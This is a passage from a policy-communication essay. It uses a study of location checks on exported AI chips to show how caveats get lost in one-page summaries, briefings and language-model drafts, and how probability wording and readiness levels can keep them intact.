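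Food safety offers a better argument for an unqualified answer. Scientists at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) sometimes object that officials want to know whether a food is safe, not the probability that it is. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* responds that "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty, and that once someone has defined that level, a scientist can answer yes or no. A chip researcher could do the same if Congress said how much smuggling a check had to catch and how much money to assume smugglers would spend on beating it. Without such a standard, a writer who calls the check "proven" is deciding how much risk the reader should accept.

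### The "Catch-22" over global validation

People can also use caveats to postpone a decision they dislike. The CAIS Action Fund accused the chip industry of this, calling the trade associations' demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" a "Catch-22".

The associations' concern was reasonable, because the law would apply to chips worldwide and a prototype that works in one well-connected data centre may raise false alarms elsewhere. If just 1 per cent of 100,000 legal chips failed the check, officials would have 1,000 cases to investigate, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had few officers in Asia to do so. A small trial might not reveal this problem, and companies and their customers would have to deal with the mistakes once the law was in force.

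However, a test at global scale requires nearly global deployment. The companies asking for the evidence control the chips needed to produce it and, as the Fund points out, profit from every sale wherever the chip ends up. Unless the associations say how many chips, which countries and what error rate would satisfy them, they could keep asking for more evidence indefinitely while smuggling continues.

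Much of this disagreement is about how much harm waiting does. In the earlier example, waiting was worth 0. Suppose instead that it is worth −4 because more chips reach China, and that a trial causes the same delay. The mandate is now better than waiting if its chance of success is above 44 per cent, rather than 60 per cent. A trial is worth 10p − 5, where p is the mandate's chance of success, so a trial is the best option only when that chance is between 10 and 67 per cent. At 75 per cent, the government should now impose the mandate without a trial, whereas a trial was the better choice when waiting did no harm. Supporters who think smuggling is very harmful and opponents who think it is minor could therefore accept the same caveat and still disagree about what to do.

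Companies could have escaped the Catch-22 by deploying the technology voluntarily. Nvidia later put its location software on more than 100,000 processors without a legal mandate. This weakens the claim that only a law could produce the evidence, but also shows that the industry could have started gathering it sooner. A compromise trial in a few countries would have needed a published error rate, a fixed end date and some participants trying to cheat.

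The dispute is also an example of what Manski (2011), in *Policy analysis with incredible certitude*, calls "duelling certitudes", in which analysts start from different assumptions, reach contradictory conclusions and all sound certain. Readers would see much less of a contradiction if they knew what each side assumes about the chip's owner when it says "proven" or "untested".

### What a missing caveat can cost

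A lost caveat could do damage when legislators set a deadline. A legislator who thinks a technology is ready will set an early date, and companies may then have to ship a weak version or miss the date. The 2025 bill allowed 180 days, about a third of the shortest time in which CNAS thought companies could harden their chips. However, the bill did not require hardened chips, and it required only feasible techniques, which offered some protection. Rehman assumes that industry pressure later extended the deadline to a year, but gives no evidence, and nobody has shown that a missing caveat led to the 180-day deadline.

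Researchers may also lose credibility when a mechanism disappoints. In *Perspectives on econometric modelling to inform policy*, a British interview study about minimum prices for alcohol, one academic did not expect ministers to say "40 fewer deaths plus or minus 35" but wanted them to acknowledge that the figure came from a model, since they would be open to criticism if the prediction failed. Van der Bles similarly warned, in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, that people may react badly if they feel misled. Both predictions are plausible, but neither comes from a measurement. The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues measured trust just after people read a number, not after it turned out to be wrong.

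Foreign governments also read the condensed versions. In one documented case, a Chinese regulator used an unqualified claim about readiness when it summoned Nvidia in 2025. It is unclear whether a caveat would have prevented the summons.

An effect on Congress is even harder to find. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). One more caveat would probably not have changed that result. The bill's details were more open to argument. The committee's version left the choice of method open and, ZDNet Korea reports, let the Commerce Secretary waive some rules that threatened American competitiveness. Doubts about the technology may have contributed to this flexibility, but so may lobbying. In 2025, according to Eastland, Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support,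 that got a different chip bill removed from the annual defence package.

If the Chip Security Act becomes law, the caveats could matter more to the Commerce Department than they did to the committee, because the department would have to decide whether to rely on pings, inspections or both.

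## How can a one-page summary keep the caveats that matter?

Someone writing a one-page summary has to choose the caveats the reader needs and word them so that the next writer cannot easily cut them. IAPS's finding on location verification is a good exercise because several short documents have already omitted its caveats. The versions below condense the finding for a legislator deciding whether to require location checks on exported AI chips. They are written as if in 2024, when IAPS reached the finding.

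### Choosing the caveats

Before drafting, the writer lists every caveat in the study. The writer then asks how each one could change the reader's decision.

| Caveat in the IAPS paper | What it could change | Shortest version that keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Owners with money and skill could fake the result | Whether to rely on the checks alone | Headline |
| The method is an early concept | The deadline, and whether to start with a trial | 50 words |
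| It locates a chip only to within about 10 to 1,000 km | What officials can use it for | 50 words, without the numbers |
| It does not switch chips off | Whether objections to kill switches apply | 50 words |
| A slow reply proves nothing, and legal chips may fail | How many investigators to pay for | 150 words |
| A chip registry would make cheating much harder | Whether to create one | 150 words |
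| The cost estimate is tentative | Very little | 150 words, as "probably" |
| Attackers could take over the servers | Where to put the servers | None |
| Private cables can speed up replies | How engineers calculate distance | None |

Some caveats matter more to engineers than to legislators. For example, IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers used to locate a chip could shift its apparent position by about 700 km. An official choosing sites for those servers needs to know that, so the writer should save the full list of caveats for the next document.

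The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets a useful rule for borderline cases in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203. American intelligence analysts must explicitly state any assumption that is the "linchpin" of an argument and explain what follows if it is wrong. One linchpin of the IAPS finding is the assumption that a chip can keep its key secret. In the short versions, "fake the result" covers an owner who extracts that key, so a legislator learns the consequence without the cryptography.

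### The 150-word version

| Sound version | Faulty version |
|---|---|
| Software could cheaply show that an AI chip is outside China, unless its owner has the money and skill to fake the result. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. A fast reply means the chip must be nearby. A slow one proves nothing, so officials must investigate, and some legal chips would fail. The check should deter companies that fear being caught. Well-funded shell companies and hostile states could sometimes beat it, though a registry of chips would make that much harder. It locates a chip only to within about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, and it cannot switch one off. The servers would probably cost less than $1 million in total over several years. As of 2024, this is an early concept (about level 3 of 9 on NASA's readiness scale). Chip companies should start by trying it on the chips that smugglers most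 want. | Tracking AI chips is now feasible and cheap. A new study finds that a simple software update could tell regulators where any advanced chip is, with no new hardware and for less than $1,000,000. Each chip would exchange encrypted messages with a network of secure servers around the world, which would calculate its position to within 10 kilometres. Unlike GPS, which a smuggler can fool for about $200, the system would be difficult to spoof. It would respect privacy, because it would not allow invasive monitoring of owners. Smugglers could no longer pretend that chips in Shanghai were in Tokyo. Regulators could catch them, recover stolen chips and find hidden data centres. The technology would also help American companies by reducing the need for broad export bans. More research would be useful on some of the technical details. Congress should require location verification on every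 exported AI chip without delay. |

The sound version puts the most important caveat in the same sentence as the claim. If the sentence ended at "China" and the caveat followed in a new one beginning "However", a journalist could quote the first sentence accurately and still mislead readers. To drop the caveat now, the journalist would have to cut the sentence in half, which people are less likely to do by accident.

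It also names the people who could beat the check, because a legislator could not tell whether "sophisticated actors" meant a foreign intelligence service or any smuggler with a good engineer. The price of beating the check would be more useful still, but no reliable figure exists. IAPS estimates that leasing a private fibre line between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month, which a large smuggling ring could easily afford. But a faster line does not defeat a strict limit based on the speed of light in fibre, so it would be wrong to present this estimate as the price of beating the check.

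The sound version omits the engineering details and IAPS's open questions about oversight and the law. Omitting the questions is acceptable in a summary that recommends only a trial by chip companies, but a summary recommending a law would have to include them, because Congress would need to answer them.

The faulty version is more typical of real one-pagers, and nearly all of it has some basis in the paper. Its 10 kilometres is the best figure in a range. "Where any advanced chip is" describes the harder problem, and IAPS did not consider a solution to that ready. The line about GPS is true, but it takes up space that should have gone to the warning about capable owners. The only caveat is that more research would be useful, which doesn't help the legislator understand what might go wrong. IAPS also did not recommend a mandate for every chip.

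### Fifty words and a headline

| | Sound version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | Software could cheaply show that an AI chip is outside China, unless its owner has the money and skill to fake the result. It cannot pinpoint a missing chip or switch one off. As of 2024, it is an early concept, so chip companies should start with a small trial. | Researchers have found a cheap and secure way to track AI chips. A simple software update would tell regulators where each chip is and would be harder to fool than GPS. It would cost less than $1 million. Further research is needed, but Congress should act now to stop smuggling. |
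| Headline | Cheap software check could deter many AI chip smugglers, but not the best funded | New technology can track every AI chip on Earth |

The sound 50-word version keeps the first sentence whole and drops the slow replies, the registry, the range and the cost figure. A legislator would need those details to design a rule, but can support a small trial without them. Ten of the words cover what the mechanism cannot do, because readers who hear that software can check on a chip may well assume it can also find or disable one.

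The sound headline keeps almost nothing about readiness except the word "could". That is tolerable because nobody should draft a law from a headline, and the text beneath this one doesn't seem to contradict it. An opponent's faulty headline, "AI chip tracking is easy to beat, study finds", would be just as misleading, since IAPS expected the checks to deter most people who might try to cheat.

### Stating readiness on a scale

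NASA developed technology readiness levels to describe how mature a technology is, and the US Defense Department and many other organisations have adopted them. At level 1 of nine, researchers have observed only the basic principles. At level 3, analysis and early experiments suggest that the central idea can work. At level 4, the main parts work together in a laboratory, and at level 6 a prototype works in a "relevant environment", meaning conditions similar to real use. At level 9, the finished system has worked in real use.

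IAPS did not assign a level to location verification. Level 3 is a fair estimate for 2024, because the paper applied the method to real network measurements but described no working system for AI chips.

By late 2026, the technology's readiness level depended on the chip's owner. It had reached level 9 for cooperative owners, because Nvidia's software was running on more than 100,000 processors. For smugglers, a test in a relevant environment has to include someone trying to cheat, and without published results from such a test, it is hard to justify anything above level 4. An updated summary could therefore read, "Software can show where a cooperative owner's chips are (level 9 of 9), but nobody has published a test against owners who cheat (level 4)." Supporters who call the technology "proven" and opponents who call it "untested" could both accept that sentence.

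A level is still a judgement, and an advocate can justify a higher one by defining the test environment loosely. It also doesn't account for cost or whether the mechanism is a good idea. But a legislator who sees "level 4" can at least ask which tests the technology has passed.

### Words and numbers for likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives fixed meanings to words such as "likely" (more than 66 per cent) and "very likely" (more than 90 per cent). *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study that Budescu and three colleagues published in 2014 on whether the public understands these words as intended. They collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the intended probability in each.

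In every sample, the answers were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Most people took "very likely" to mean about 70 per cent, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Readers did better when the sentence included the number, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that 40 per cent of interpretations then matched the IPCC's definitions, compared with 27 per cent when readers had only a link to a table of definitions. Readers opened the table about one time in eight.

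Even 40 per cent is low. Budescu thinks this is partly because the IPCC's definition of "very likely" is more extreme than the everyday meaning. He recommends changing the IPCC's definitions and always printing a numerical range beside the phrase.

Wintle and colleagues tested the American intelligence scale, whose categories do not overlap.

| Term in ICD 203 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
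| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

They asked 924 people for the lowest and highest probability that a phrase could mean, and measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range. Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 per cent, for example, would share 10 percentage points with the official 5 to 20. The two ranges together span 19 points, so the overlap is

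10 ÷ 19 ≈ 53 per cent

The average overlap was 66 per cent when the numbers followed the phrase in brackets, and 32 per cent when readers saw no numbers. Putting the numbers in a linked table or a pop-up box was not substantially better than leaving them out. A one-page summary that defines its terms in a footnote would probably do little better than one that leaves them undefined.

Different organisations also give the same word different meanings. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent for American intelligence analysts and 66 to 100 per cent for the IPCC. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists two more definitions, 66 to 90 per cent at the European Food Safety Authority and 60 to 90 per cent at NATO. When IAPS writes that a system would "likely" cost less than $1,000,000, a reader cannot tell which of these ranges applies, if any. If the researchers thought the chance was about 80 per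 cent, they could have added the figure in brackets.

Word choice matters for small risks too. The IPCC recommends "unlikely" over phrases such as "a small probability", but *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) criticises this practice. A writer who wants a legislator to prepare for cheating might therefore write "there is a small chance that an owner could fake the result".

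### Separating likelihood from confidence

Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, while confidence is how good the evidence for that estimate is. A weather forecaster and a stranger might both put the chance of rain at 70 per cent, but the forecaster has better evidence. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them.

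The history of the rule is discouraging. After the 2002 Iraq estimate, Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty. NIU (2024), a National Intelligence University paper prepared in about 2019 and later released by the government, reports that agencies then disagreed about what a confidence level measured, and that senior readers were puzzled when one sentence contained both a likelihood and a confidence level. In 2013 officials told some analysts to separate the two, and in 2015 they made this a general standard, but the confusion continued. The paper suggests that the two ideas are distinct but hard to keep apart. For example, it would make little sense to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another and then express low confidence in that judgement.

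The safest course for a chip summary is to replace the confidence label with the reason for it. A legislator learns more from "nobody has published a test against owners who cheat" than from "confidence is low".

ODNI's rule is compatible with the advice to put a caveat in the same sentence as its claim, because that advice is for conditions and ODNI's rule is for comments on the quality of the evidence. "Unless its owner has the money and skill to fake the result" is a condition, and the claim is false without it. A comment on the evidence can have its own sentence because the claim stays the same without it. If someone cuts the comment, the reader loses useful information but isn't led to believe something the researchers never found.

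ODNI also asks analysts to put the main message first and, where appropriate, to name signs that would change their judgement. A one-pager on location checks could end with one, for example a published trial in which paid testers try to fool the system. A legislator reading the page a year later would know to check for such a trial.

### A fixed place for the limits

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has long put a one-page "Highlights" summary at the front of its reports. The summary has standard headings for why GAO did the study, what it found and what it recommends, so regular readers know where to look. The auditors who did the work remain responsible for the summary.

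None of those headings is specifically for the conditions under which a finding would fail. A think tank that borrowed the format could add a fourth heading, "What this does not show". An editor would notice if that section were empty, but could easily overlook a missing caveat in ordinary prose. The section should hold only secondary limits, though, such as the fact that the cost estimate is tentative. If the warning about cheating appeared only there, someone copying the findings would leave it out.

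### Choosing a name

If researchers do not give a mechanism a short, accurate name, someone else will probably name it. The University of Cambridge's news story about Sastry and colleagues' paper used short names for two of the proposals, "start switch" and "compute caps", but described remote disabling only in words too long for a headline. Several reporters wrote "kill switch" instead. That phrase was already in the paper, so the lack of a better name may only partly explain their choice.

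Short names can also mislead. The proposal would limit only how many other chips each chip can connect to, but "compute caps" sounds like a limit on how much computing a company may do.

A writer can test a name by asking someone who has not read the study to guess what the mechanism does. "Chip tracking" would probably suggest a moving dot on a map. "Country check" is closer to what IAPS thought was ready, and is short enough for a headline. For the CNAS operating licence, "renewable chip licence" would make clear that the permission expires. The name should not hide that a chip can stop working, because critics will point this out, and people may remember the critics' name for it instead.

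### Oral briefings

In a briefing, the legislator or aide has to remember the caveat and then explain it to someone else. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes meeting British parliamentarians on behalf of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict regulation of advanced AI. Members of the House of Commons typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituency work, and few of the people she met knew much about AI. She found that politicians wanted to be able to explain an issue in their own words before they supported a campaign. A pitch full of technical detail might persuade them during the meeting, but they would soon forget it.

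It is better to make a caveat the memorable part of a briefing than to drop it. IAPS did this by comparing location checks to a spam filter. An aide who tells a colleague that the technology is "a spam filter for smuggling" passes on both the benefit and the main limit. "GPS for chips" is just as easy to repeat, but it suggests pinpoint accuracy and leaves out the possibility of cheating.

Tying the caveat to an action should also help, because it gives an aide a practical reason to remember it. In a later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls a parliamentarian interrupting her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A briefer on chip smuggling could answer, "Pay for some inspectors, because the software will miss the best-funded smugglers."

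She also advises advocates to be open about how certain they are, and not to change their message to please different parties. An advocate who tells supporters that location checks are proven but tells sceptics that they are experimental will lose credibility when the two groups talk to each other.

Her accounts are useful evidence about what politicians have time for, but weaker evidence about how accurately they retain what they hear. She reports that one in three lawmakers in her first set of meetings publicly supported ControlAI's campaign. That shows the briefings were persuasive, but not how well the lawmakers could explain the arguments a month later or which qualifications they remembered. A briefer can check understanding during the meeting by asking the aide how they would describe the mechanism to their boss, and can leave the 50-word version behind.

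### Checking a language model's summary

A writer who asks a language model for a first draft can give it detailed instructions. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) includes a good set for summarising science for the public, which tells the model to preserve hedged wording, units and statistical qualifiers, and not to strengthen any claim. The instructions also ask for the study's acknowledged limitations, but put them in the last part of the summary, where an editor short of space is likely to start cutting. For a policy summary, the writer should ask for each condition in the same sentence as its claim. Even that may not be enough, since a plain request for accuracy made most models worse in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests.

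The model also needs the whole study, not just the abstract. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The test covered only one model and a few journals from one publisher. But the IAPS paper shows how this could happen, because its warning about capable owners comes only after the executive summary, and a model given only that summary would miss it.

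Abstracts may be getting less cautious as well. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8 per cent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, after language models came into wide use. For 200-word abstracts, that is only about one fewer hedging word in every 12 abstracts. The fall may have happened because writers use models that remove hedges, but the figures cannot prove it.

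Whoever checks the draft should compare five things with the source:

- The main claim. Does the study attach an "if", "unless" or "assuming" to it, perhaps several pages later?
- Verbs about readiness. "Could show", "can show" and "shows" describe three different stages of development.
- Numbers. Each needs its unit, year and range, and the reader should know whether it is a count or an estimate.
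- General statements with no quantity, such as "location checks deter smugglers". *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that scientists, laypeople and two leading language models interpret such statements differently, and warns that models may read them more broadly than the authors intended. "Most companies that fear being caught" leaves less room for this.
- The recommendation. The draft should ask the same people to do the same thing as the study does.

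### What a careful author cannot control

An author controls the first summary but not how others retell it. In the trial of health press releases, four in five news stories left out the caveat about cause and effect even when it was in the release. Putting the caveat in the same sentence as the claim should make it harder to cut, but an advocate can still write a new sentence without it. A careful page may also get less attention, since the faulty versions above are livelier than the sound ones and their recommendations are bolder.

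Most of this advice has not been tested on AI governance documents. The studies of the IPCC and intelligence scales measured whether members of the public understood a probability they had just read. None examined whether readers remember a condition that begins with "unless". Only 3 per cent of Wintle and colleagues' participants were from the United States. The advice on names and spoken comparisons rests mostly on a few cases and common sense.

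Researchers could fill part of this gap with a small experiment. They would give half of a group of legislative staff the sound 150-word version and the other half the faulty one. Each person would brief a colleague the next day, and the researchers would count how many of the conditions the colleague could state.
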